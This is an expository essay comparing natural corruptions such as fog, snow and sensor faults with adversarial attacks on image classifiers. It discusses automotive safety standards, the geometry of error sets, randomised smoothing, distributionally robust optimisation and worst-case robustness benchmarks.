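Natural failures can also repeat, which is easy to miss if we assume that their patterns are independent. A low sun may blind cameras at the same junction on every clear evening in March, and all cars with the same software will fail there together. But such failures depend on the sun's position and the road layout, so a tester can find them by driving the route at the right hour. These conditions also don't change in response to a fix, whereas an attacker can look for new weaknesses in the updated software.

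Another difference is that publishing a model's internals can help an attacker a great deal but has no effect on the model's error rate in fog. Kannan and colleagues list results for an ImageNet classifier with an older defence, *ensemble adversarial training*. It classified 1.3% of attacked images correctly when the attacker had full access to it, and 47.1% when the attacker had to compute the changes to the images on a substitute model. Its accuracy under earlier substitute attacks was 66.6%, so secrecy gave less protection as attacks improved.

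Gilmer and colleagues quote older security research that advises designers to assume they can keep very little secret, while warning that an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic an assumption. Designers can often limit an attacker's number of tries more easily than the attacker's knowledge of the model. A social network, for instance, might ban a user after the first upload of a forbidden image, which would prevent the user from making 5,000 attempts. Designers cannot limit how many snowflakes a car encounters, but they don't need to, because the failure rate is fixed.

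### What to fix, and when a defence pays

A developer with limited time has to decide which errors to reduce first. Suppose that fog appears in 10% of a car's images and the model errs on 4% of them, while an unusual reflection appears in 0.01% and the model errs on 80% of those. Halving the errors in fog lowers the overall error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is 25 times as much as removing every error caused by the reflection. If both conditions occur only by chance, the developer should work on fog first. But an attacker who can reproduce the reflection would use it every time, and improvements in fog would not prevent that.

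*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives a similar distinction for protecting physical sites. In its model, the best policy against chance events concentrates a limited budget on the sites where it has the most effect. The best policy against an opponent who chooses the target spreads the budget to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Some defences against attackers reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often an attacker is present. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, a model's expected accuracy is

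(1 − q) · (accuracy without attack) + q · (accuracy under attack)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot from Kannan and colleagues that compares models in this way. The ALP defence does better than no defence only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and stay within the threat model of the test. With ALP, the classifier was right on 72% of ordinary images. If the plot uses the accuracies under attack given above, 27.9% and 0.7%, then the 7.1% threshold implies that ALP lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two points.

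The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because Engstrom and colleagues found that under their stronger attack both the defended and the undefended network were right on roughly 0% of images. If the defence gains nothing under attack and lowers accuracy by two points otherwise, no proportion of attackers would justify using it. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the same defence made a network's answers steadier under mild noise, blur and snow. As the view predicts, success against weather did not bring success against attack, although the defence's designers had aimed it only at attackers.

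A more general weakness of the calculation is that it treats the presence of attackers as a fixed frequency, like the number of snowy days in a year. But a system that is easy to fool may attract more attackers, so q can depend on the defence. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker*, address this problem for governments that face terrorists. In their model, the attacker may or may not be strategic, and the probability that a strategic attacker strikes a given target is calculated from where the government has placed its defences. The frequency of snowfall can be read directly from a weather record.

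### Two standards for cars

The car industry has built the distinction into its standards. Weather falls under the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that occur even though no part of the car has broken down, for example because the software can't perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with varied environmental conditions. The standard uses the term *triggering condition* for the specific circumstance that sets off such a hazard. According to its introduction, these problems are relevant to systems that use machine learning. Engineers evaluate the scenarios they know about, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and may restrict the system's use or have it hand control to someone else.

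ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). A central term in that standard is *attack feasibility*, the ease with which someone could carry out the actions an attack requires. Snow can be described by how often it occurs, but attack feasibility does not apply to it. The standard is also meant to help manufacturers keep up with "evolving attack methods", and it requires them to manage vulnerabilities until they end cybersecurity support for the vehicle.

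The separation is not complete. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers also continue to monitor cars on the road after release. A printed sticker that makes a camera misread a sign is hard to classify, because it is an attack but nobody has broken into the car's electronics. The overview table in ISO 21448 places attacks on "vehicle security vulnerabilities" under the cybersecurity standard, and weaknesses of AI-based algorithms and foreseeable misuse by other road users under ISO 21448. The sticker seems to concern both teams of engineers, and if a manufacturer divides the work strictly between them, neither team might address it.

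### Cases near the boundary

The who-goes-first argument needs a distribution that doesn't depend on the model, and it is simplest if that distribution also stays constant, but weather changes. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.1% in a region without freezing rain, and the operator moves it to a region where freezing rain affects 2% of images. If the model fails on 30% of those, its overall error rate rises to about 0.7%. The earlier run of 3,000 images without a failure does not predict this increase. The remedy is to collect new data, which will remain useful after the developer has trained on it.

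Sensors also change as lens covers collect scratches and individual pixels fail, in a different pattern on each car. This damage doesn't depend on the model, but it makes test results from new cameras less reliable as the cameras age.

People also influence which natural conditions a system operates in. An operator may suspend a driverless taxi service in dense fog because the model fails there, so the inputs come to depend on the model's behaviour in a way that reduces errors. This dependence can also increase errors, as when drivers learn that a system works well in light fog and start to rely on it in thicker fog. Neither the operator nor the drivers want the system to fail, so an input can depend on the model without being an attack. It also means a developer can't always assume that the conditions of use will stay the same after an improvement.

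Conversely, some hostile acts don't depend on the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal can defeat stop-sign recognition by knocking the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Wind can blow the same sign down. Either way, the car's camera records the same junction without a sign, and the car has to cross it safely. If a vandal knocks down signs at random, a developer can estimate how often it happens and plan for it, as with wind. That estimate stops being valid if the vandal starts choosing junctions where a particular car is known to rely on the sign.

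An attacker might also wait for fog. Suppose that a model errs on 0.1% of images over a whole year but on 5% of those in dense fog. An attacker who acts only on mornings with dense fog faces an error rate 50 times the yearly average without altering any pixels. The fog is natural and does not depend on the model, but the attacker chooses the morning because the model errs more in fog. Neither a yearly average nor a test that allows only small pixel changes would show this risk. Reporting accuracy in dense fog separately would show it, at least for an attacker who can choose only the hour.

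## The case that both expose the same weakness

An attacker who waits for fog exploits errors that the model would make anyway. On a second view, attackers who compute pixel changes do much the same. On this view, the model gets a great many possible images wrong. Random noise sometimes produces one of them, and an attacker searches for the one nearest to the original image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a model's error rate in random noise implies adversarial examples about as close to the original image as the ones attackers find.

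### Errors as a region of space

An image with n colour values is a point in n-dimensional space. CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072. The *error set* E contains every point that the classifier labels wrongly.

Average-case robustness depends on how much of the space around an image the error set fills, while worst-case robustness depends on how close the error set comes to the image. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

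A small error set can be closer to an image than a large one, so linking size to distance requires an assumption about the set's shape. The simplest assumption is that the set is a *half-space*, meaning that a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold, has this kind of boundary.

Let x₀ be a correctly classified image and d its distance from the boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it by more than d in the one direction perpendicular to the boundary. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, including that one, so

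μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative for error rates below one half, which makes d positive.

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. An attacker who spread the change evenly over the image would shift each colour value by about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas the noise shifts them by about 25.

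The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Each of the n colour values adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise, so the total length is about σ√n. In three dimensions that would be 0.17, less than the 0.23 distance to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54, but the distance to the boundary is still 0.23 because only one direction affects the answer. An attacker who knows that direction can put the whole change into it, while most of the length of random noise lies in the thousands of other directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already derived this √n ratio for boundaries that curve only slightly.

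The formula also shows why adversarial examples are hard to remove. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.26. To double the original distance, the developer would have to reduce the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

### What holds for any shape

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but a theorem called the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* covers error sets of any shape. Take an image, add Gaussian noise, and let μ again be the share of noisy copies in the error set. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most

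−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

and it equals this value when the error set is a half-space. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design or training. The flat boundary is the best case, and the only way to raise the limit at a given noise level is to make fewer errors in noise.

The theorem applies to noisy copies, not to the clean photograph x₀. A classifier could be right about every image within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong about every image farther away. It would also err on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error. But the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, so no small change to it could cause one. Attackers usually start from clean images. Whether real networks resemble the half-space or this sphere is an empirical question.

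### How close real networks come

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network's error rate reached 1%. They then searched for the nearest error with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. They tested normally trained and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

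For most images, the measured distance to the nearest error was close to the half-space prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors somewhat farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. That rate implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, roughly in line with the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that class. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. The nearest error of any type can therefore be much closer than the rate of one type of error implies.

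Noise training and adversarial training each helped against both problems. Noise training did more to raise the noise level a network could tolerate, and adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error. The researchers also measured the distance from noisy copies to their nearest errors. For five networks, it was close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had increased this distance mainly by reducing errors in noise.

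The exception was a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each grey value into black or white, which removes small changes but also makes the decision boundary far from flat. Networks trained on photographs therefore tend to show the link between noise and attack, but a defence can break it.

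### Noise as a check on defences

Finding the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, but measuring errors in noise takes only random sampling. Ford and colleagues used noise tests to re-examine published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, coarser colours, denoising and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences disrupted the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks missed errors that were still there. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Their inventors could have noticed the problem with this quick test before anyone designed a stronger attack.

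The test can also raise a false alarm. The MNIST network would fail it, even though that network does resist small changes.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show how easily noise can miss a nearby error. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and could attack about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image:

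| Maximum length of the random changes | Vulnerable images with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% |
| 5 times the attack | 2.57% |
| 10 times the attack | 40.57% |

The half-space picture explains why the short changes failed. When noise is twice as long as the attack, the boundary is about 28 standard deviations away in the attack's direction. But even with changes ten times as long as the attack, a flat boundary would produce less than one error in ten million tries, far too few to explain the 40.57%. Either some boundaries must curve towards the image, or there must be errors closer than the ones the attack found.

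A noise test is therefore informative only if the noise is many times longer than the attacks of interest. Even then, passing the test supports only a modest claim. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its error rate there is probably below 0.1%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then probably at least 0.31 away, which is still a change few people would notice.

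Sutton and colleagues also found that training on noise barely reduced their networks' vulnerability and greatly lowered their accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks. The two groups used different networks, so the benefit of noise training may depend on the network's design.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same geometry to build a classifier that provably resists small changes. Its method, *randomised smoothing*, turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

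Let p_A be the share of noisy copies on which f gives the most common answer, and p_B the share for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If f is steadier, with p_A at 99% and p_B at 1%, R is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the classifier that an attacker would like best. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and with two classes, g changes its answer only if f changes its answer on enough copies to bring p_A down to one half. Of all classifiers that start with the same p_A, the one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to

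Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the half-space formula again, because 1 − p_A is the error rate μ when the most common answer is correct. For an ordinary network, the formula estimates the distance to the nearest error and can be far off if the boundary is not flat. For g, it gives a guaranteed minimum for that distance whatever the shape of f's boundary, because a few errors close to the image cannot change the most common answer among the noisy copies.

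Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 they had trained on noisy images. The table gives the share of test images that g classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius. It also gives g's accuracy on the same images without any guarantee.

| Radius | Correct with guarantee | Correct without guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
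| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 is right on about 76% of clean images, so the guarantee lowers accuracy, and larger radii lower it further. The guarantee also takes time to compute, because the shares p_A and p_B have to be estimated by sampling. The researchers used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. A prediction without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

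The amount of sampling that smoothing requires was still a problem in 2025. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the state of the art in certification because it works with large networks of any design, but says it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. Smoothing also still requires a base classifier that handles noise well, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the often poor accuracy of smoothed classifiers to base classifiers that handle noise poorly.

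A competing approach avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change. If the output changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input and is m away from the decision threshold, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the approach to between 1 and 2 billion parameters and reports gains of up to 8% over earlier networks of this type in certified accuracy at radius 1.

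Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one. If an attacker has already altered an image, the system may certify the wrong answer. The usual guarantees are also unlikely to cover images that have been rotated or shifted, although researchers have extended smoothing to some geometric changes.

### Fog and snow lie outside the ball

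The main objection to this view is that its mathematics concerns Gaussian noise, while fog and snow make large, structured changes. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 colour values. Brightening all of them by one level on the 0 to 255 scale moves the image by a distance of about 1.5, which is outside a certified radius of 1. Fog that changes the average colour value by a fifth of the full range moves the image by about 78 or more. The network may still classify the foggy image correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee that.

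Ford and colleagues' own results support the objection. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
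| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Overall average | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training and noise training both raised average accuracy, mostly through large gains on noise and some kinds of blur. In fog, both lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. In the densest fog, accuracy was 76.6% with ordinary training, 44.2% with adversarial training and 38.0% with noise training. An ImageNet network trained on stronger noise also gained 27 points in Gaussian noise but lost 6 in fog.

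The half-space picture can accommodate this loss, although it doesn't predict it. Fog moves an image in a particular direction, so whether the image crosses the boundary depends on how much of that movement is towards it. Suppose fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by 11. In an ordinary network, the boundary is 0.2 away and 1% of the movement is towards it, so the image moves 0.11 closer and the network still classifies it correctly. In an adversarially trained network, the boundary is three times as far away, at 0.6, but its orientation has changed so that 10% of the movement is towards it. The image now moves 1.1 closer and crosses. The second network handles noise and attack better, because they depend only on the distance to the boundary, but it handles fog worse, because fog also depends on the boundary's direction. Later work traced the loss to fog's smooth, large-scale patterns.

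Sensor noise fits the theory best of all natural shifts, except for banding and black-level errors, which shift many pixels together. Artificial snow is an intermediate case, because training with noise helped a little and adversarial training made almost no difference.

Defenders of the view can reply that the shared weakness is networks' reliance on superficial patterns that happen to predict the label in their training data, which is a broader problem than sensitivity to small changes. Noise and fog disrupt some of these patterns by chance, while an attacker searches for the most harmful disruption.

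Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer newer evidence that such a weakness exists. They started from images of pure noise and adjusted each one until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied mainly in about 10. The network therefore confidently assigns to each class a vast range of images that no person would put in it. Across 18 networks, those that accepted a smaller range of images resisted attacks better, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range than people do. The experiment did not include weather, so it supports a link between noise and attack more than one between weather and attack.

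A common cause doesn't guarantee a common remedy, because training can replace one superficial pattern with another. Ford and colleagues found an example in an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of that noise, the network classified 57% of images correctly, but it managed only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same corruption saved as compressed JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody designed the compression to fool the network.

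## The case for testing against the worst weather

Some researchers would test a model on the snow it handles worst, as if an attacker had chosen the weather. They reason that a developer rarely knows how often a sensor will fail in a particular way, or how much fog a car will drive through in its lifetime, and that a rare condition can cause a large share of the harm. They would rather prepare for unfavourable conditions than rely on an estimate of the average.

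### Dead pixels and an imaginary opponent

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) made an early version of this argument, about missing inputs. Their example is a face-recognition system whose camera loses a few pixels over the years. A classifier that relies heavily on one of those pixels will then do much worse. The developer can't know which pixels will fail, and the assumption that they fail at random may be wrong. Globerson and Roweis therefore treated training as a game against an opponent who deletes from each example the K inputs whose loss most harms the current classifier.

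Their classifier multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the products. With a label y of +1 or −1, the margin y·Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ is positive when the classifier is right. Ordinary training penalises any margin below 1. The worst-case version first subtracts s, the sum of the K largest contributions to the margin:

loss = max(0, 1 − (y·Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ − s))

Suppose two classifiers both reach a margin of 2 on an example with three inputs. The inputs contribute 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first classifier and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 in the second. Neither has any loss while all three inputs work. When the opponent deletes the input that contributes most, the first classifier's margin falls to 0.2, a loss of 0.8. The second keeps a margin of 1.3 and still has no loss. Training against the opponent therefore spreads the weight over many inputs.

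Globerson and Roweis tested the method on handwritten digits by deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. Its error rate rose less than that of a standard linear classifier, so preparing for a hostile opponent also helped against random damage. However, they chose K, the number of deleted pixels to prepare for, using extra images with the same amount of random damage as the test images. The method doesn't assume which pixels will fail, but its users still have to estimate how many will.

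Their opponent is also harsher than a broken camera, because it can delete different pixels from each picture, while a dead pixel is missing from all of them. The researchers considered deleting the same inputs from every example, but this seemed too hard to compute for more than a few deletions.

Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, replied that such worst cases are very unlikely in practice and that preparing for them takes too much computation. They minimise the expected loss instead. The developer specifies how likely each kind of damage is, for instance that every input vanishes with probability q, and trains on the average over all possible damage. For a linear model with squared error, this average has an exact formula, so nobody has to generate damaged copies:

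E[(w·x̃ − y)²] = (w·E[x̃] − y)² + Σⱼ wⱼ²·Var(x̃ⱼ)

Here x̃ is the damaged input. The last term penalises large weights on unreliable inputs, so this method also spreads the weight, but usually less. If one of the three inputs in the example disappears at random, the first classifier's average loss is 0.27, a third of its worst-case loss. With 100 inputs, one of which contributes 1.8 of the margin, the average loss would be 0.008, while the worst-case loss would still be 0.8.

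The choice between the two methods depends largely on whether the developer can measure how often damage occurs. Van der Maaten and colleagues mention search engines, which drop an input when it takes too long to compute. The operator can count how often that happens and train accordingly, but the maker of a new camera can't yet measure how often damage will occur in the camera's tenth year of use.

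### The worst distribution in a set

A compromise is to let the opponent choose how often each kind of damage occurs, within limits. This is called *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The developer defines a set U of probability distributions that the model might meet and looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

max_{Q∈U} E_{(x,y)∼Q} [ loss(θ; x, y) ]

For each candidate model, the formula finds the distribution Q in the set U that gives the highest average loss. The best model is the one with the lowest such loss. If U contains only one distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary average-case training. A larger set makes the developer more cautious.

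As an example, consider a region with clear weather in 90% of hours, rain in 9% and fog in 1%. Two models have the following error rates:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 5% | 40% | 1.75% |
| Model B | 2% | 5% | 20% | 2.45% |

Model A has a lower average error rate than model B but does worse in fog, the worst condition. Fog fills 1% of the hours but causes 23% of model A's errors. If fog replaces some of the clear hours, both models' average error rates rise, but A's rises faster. Once fog exceeds about 4.3% of hours, B has the lower average.

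Under DRO, the choice of model depends on how much fog the developer considers possible. The next table gives each model's average error under the worst distribution in each of four sets.

| Distributions in the set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% fog | 1.75% | 2.45% |
| Up to 3% fog | 2.53% | 2.81% |
| Up to 10% fog | 5.26% | 4.07% |
| Any mix of the three conditions | 40% | 20% |

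A developer who is sure that fog will stay below 3% should choose A, but one who also sells cars in a foggy valley, where the share might reach 10%, should choose B. In the last row, the worst mix is fog all the time, so the result is each model's error rate in fog.

Rare conditions can also matter more because errors in them do more harm. At 1% fog, model B causes less total harm than A if an error in fog is more than 4.5 times as harmful as an error in other weather. A developer who knows the harm and the frequencies can still use an average, with each error weighted by its harm, so greater harm alone doesn't justify worst-case methods. DRO becomes useful when the frequencies are uncertain.

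A developer can train a model for the worst weather by giving each weather condition a weight and raising the weights of the conditions with the highest current loss, so that training concentrates on them. This works poorly when fog is so thick that the image no longer contains the information the model needs. The loss in fog then stays high whatever the model learns, and training keeps concentrating on fog at the expense of rain. One remedy is to measure each condition's loss relative to the lowest loss any known model achieves in that condition.

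### Snow and fog optimised against a network

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, let an opponent design the fog itself, rather than control only how often ordinary fog appears. Their fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, as in ImageNet-C, but they adjusted its normally random numbers over 200 steps to push a network towards a particular wrong answer. In their artificial snow, they adjusted the flakes' intensity and direction.

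They report that the random versions had little effect on classifiers, while the optimised versions caused confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were also fainter than the random ones, so the visible amount of snow is a poor guide to how much it can harm a classifier.

To score a network, Kang and colleagues compare its accuracy with the best accuracy they could reach by training networks on the same attack:

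UAR = 100 × Σₖ (accuracy at strength k) / Σₖ (best trained accuracy at strength k)

The sums run over six strengths, and UAR stands for *unforeseen adversarial robustness*. The division adjusts for attacks that are hard for every network. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 15.8 for fog and 11.9 for snow on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Given the published reference accuracies, it classified about 12% of images correctly in optimised fog and 8% in optimised snow, compared with 94.2% of clean images. Networks trained on optimised fog still classified about 65% correctly at the greatest strength, so most of the foggy images must have kept enough information for a correct answer, even though the ordinary ResNet-50 didn't use it.

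Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues redesigned the snow attack and added many others in a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on clean images to 0.1% in optimised snow. Three newer networks all had clean accuracy of 86% to 87%, but their accuracy in optimised snow was 0.7%, 4.0% and 14.2%, differences that clean accuracy would not have predicted.

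A test with random snow might not have predicted them either. Kaufmann and colleagues found that networks' results on ImageNet-C correlate with their results on the unoptimised attacks. After optimisation, the pattern of results looked more like the pattern for attacks that make small pixel changes. An average-case score can therefore help a developer choose a network for typical artificial snow, but it is weak evidence of how the network will handle the worst snow the same kind of simulator can produce.

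The drop to 0.1% shows how vulnerable the network is in simulated snow, but these results don't predict its accuracy in real snow. The search sets the brightness of individual flakes to fool that one network, and real snowfall would practically never produce the same pattern.

### Searching a simulator for dangerous drives

Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion runs from one that never fails. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give this as a reason to study attacks even where there is no attacker. If a determined opponent can't make a system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. The argument requires a strong search for failures, since a weak one can miss them, as the 10-step attacks on adversarial logit pairing did.

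Engineers who test automated vehicles in simulators use searches too, but usually over conditions that could occur on a road. The settings might include fog density, the sun's height, the rate of rainfall and when a pedestrian steps out. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, which would take almost two years to test at one minute per run. A search program tries a few combinations and records how close the car came to the pedestrian each time. It then tries combinations similar to those in which the car came closest. This usually finds collisions sooner than random testing if small changes in the settings tend to cause small changes in the outcome.

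With only six settings, the program can't arrange individual snowflakes to fool the car's network. The engineers can also exclude combinations that don't occur, such as strong glare and dense fog. *Adaptive stress testing* also accounts for probability by searching for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It would rank a collision caused by a low sun and a wet road above one that requires several freak events in a row.

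The share of searched runs that end in a collision isn't the collision rate on real roads, because the program deliberately looks for conditions that cause failures. Engineers can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which weights each run by the real probability of its conditions divided by the probability that the search would choose them. If half the runs take place in fog but real fog fills 1% of hours, each foggy run counts as one fiftieth of a run. This correction requires an estimate of how often fog occurs, which worst-case testing was meant to avoid. Some failures may also come from defects in the simulator, such as fog drawn wrongly at certain densities, so someone has to check whether the failures could happen outside it.

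### Worst-condition scores for faulty sensors

Two benchmarks from 2026 report results for the worst condition alongside averages. Both deal with streams of measurements instead of pictures. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, present SensorFault-Bench, which tests models that forecast quantities such as a wind turbine's power or the traffic on a motorway. It applies eight simulated faults one at a time, including noise, drift, missing data and a sensor stuck at one value. For each fault p, a model's *degradation* is

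D(p) = (mean squared error under fault p) / (mean squared error on clean data)

and its score is the highest of the eight values. The simplest forecaster for the wind turbine repeats the last measured value. Its error rises from 0.389 on clean data to 0.514 under its worst fault, a degradation of 1.32.

Taking the maximum across faults prevents good results on seven from hiding a failure on the eighth. But within each fault, the benchmark averages over severities that vary at random from harmless to severe. Windmann and colleagues also exclude faults designed against a particular model. Their score is therefore much less pessimistic than one based on optimised snow.

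The models with the lowest error on clean data were often not the best under faults. When all sensors worked, two models forecast the wind turbine's power slightly better than GRU, a recurrent network, but GRU had the lowest error and degradation under the worst fault. On the traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error but the second-highest degradation, after Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training. Chronos-2 also degraded most on one of the other three datasets.

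In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) test models that use sensor readings to estimate a quantity that isn't measured directly, such as a tyre's temperature. Their benchmark, MuViS-C, applies ten kinds of failure to each sensor in turn at 20 levels of severity. One score is the average error over all these combinations, divided by the error on clean data. The worst-case score is the lowest severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which any failure of any sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the average value in the training data. A higher worst-case score is better.

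The table compares XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with two transformers, TST-F2F and TST-ISensD. The researchers trained TST-F2F to reconstruct readings damaged by simulated faults, and they trained TST-ISensD with whole sensors switched off at random.

| Task | Model | Average error relative to clean data | Severity at which the model is no better than a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
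| Battery charge | XGBoost | 2.16 | 0.10 |
| Battery charge | TST-F2F | 2.21 | never |
| Tyre temperature | XGBoost | 1.19 | 0.05 |
| Tyre temperature | TST-ISensD | 1.22 | 0.20 |

At least one mild failure makes XGBoost's estimates useless, while TST-F2F stays better than a constant guess even under the most severe failures of the battery's sensors. A buyer who saw only the averages would consider the models equivalent, because their average degradation is almost the same in both tasks.

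Worst-case scores can be less reliable than averages, because each depends on a single combination of failure, sensor and severity. Across the nine datasets in MuViS-C, the differences between models were statistically significant for both average measures but not for the crossing point (p = 0.187). The differences in the table are therefore better evidence about those two tasks than about the models in general.

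### The price of preparing for the worst

If the estimate of 1% fog is right, model B makes 245 errors in 10,000 images and model A makes 175, so a developer who chooses B to prepare for more fog accepts 70 extra errors. Brandt and colleagues found a similar drawback in real models. They tried three ways of making a transformer more robust, and each increased its average error on clean data across the nine datasets.

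Their heart-rate results are an extreme case. Adversarial training reduced the transformer's relative error under sensor failures from 1.82 to 1.18. But its error on clean data almost doubled, from about 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute, and its average error under failures rose from 12.5 to 15.4. The ratio fell only because the model had become much worse on clean data. Developers therefore need absolute errors as well as ratios, and both benchmarks report them.

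Defenders of worst-case methods can reply that testing a model in the worst weather doesn't make it less accurate, though training it for that weather may. A developer who finds that model A errs on 40% of foggy images can still use it and forbid driving in fog. If the car can recognise fog reliably, it could instead use A in clear weather and B in fog, which would give an average error of 1.55%, lower than with either model alone.

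Worst cases can also be more plausible than they seem to an individual driver. A condition that occurs in one of every million hours of driving is negligible for one person, but a fleet that drives a million hours a day will meet it about once a day. But the fleet also soon collects enough data to estimate how often the condition occurs, and its operator can then weigh frequency and harm as usual. Worst-case methods are most useful before such data exists, when a car is new or moves to an unfamiliar climate.

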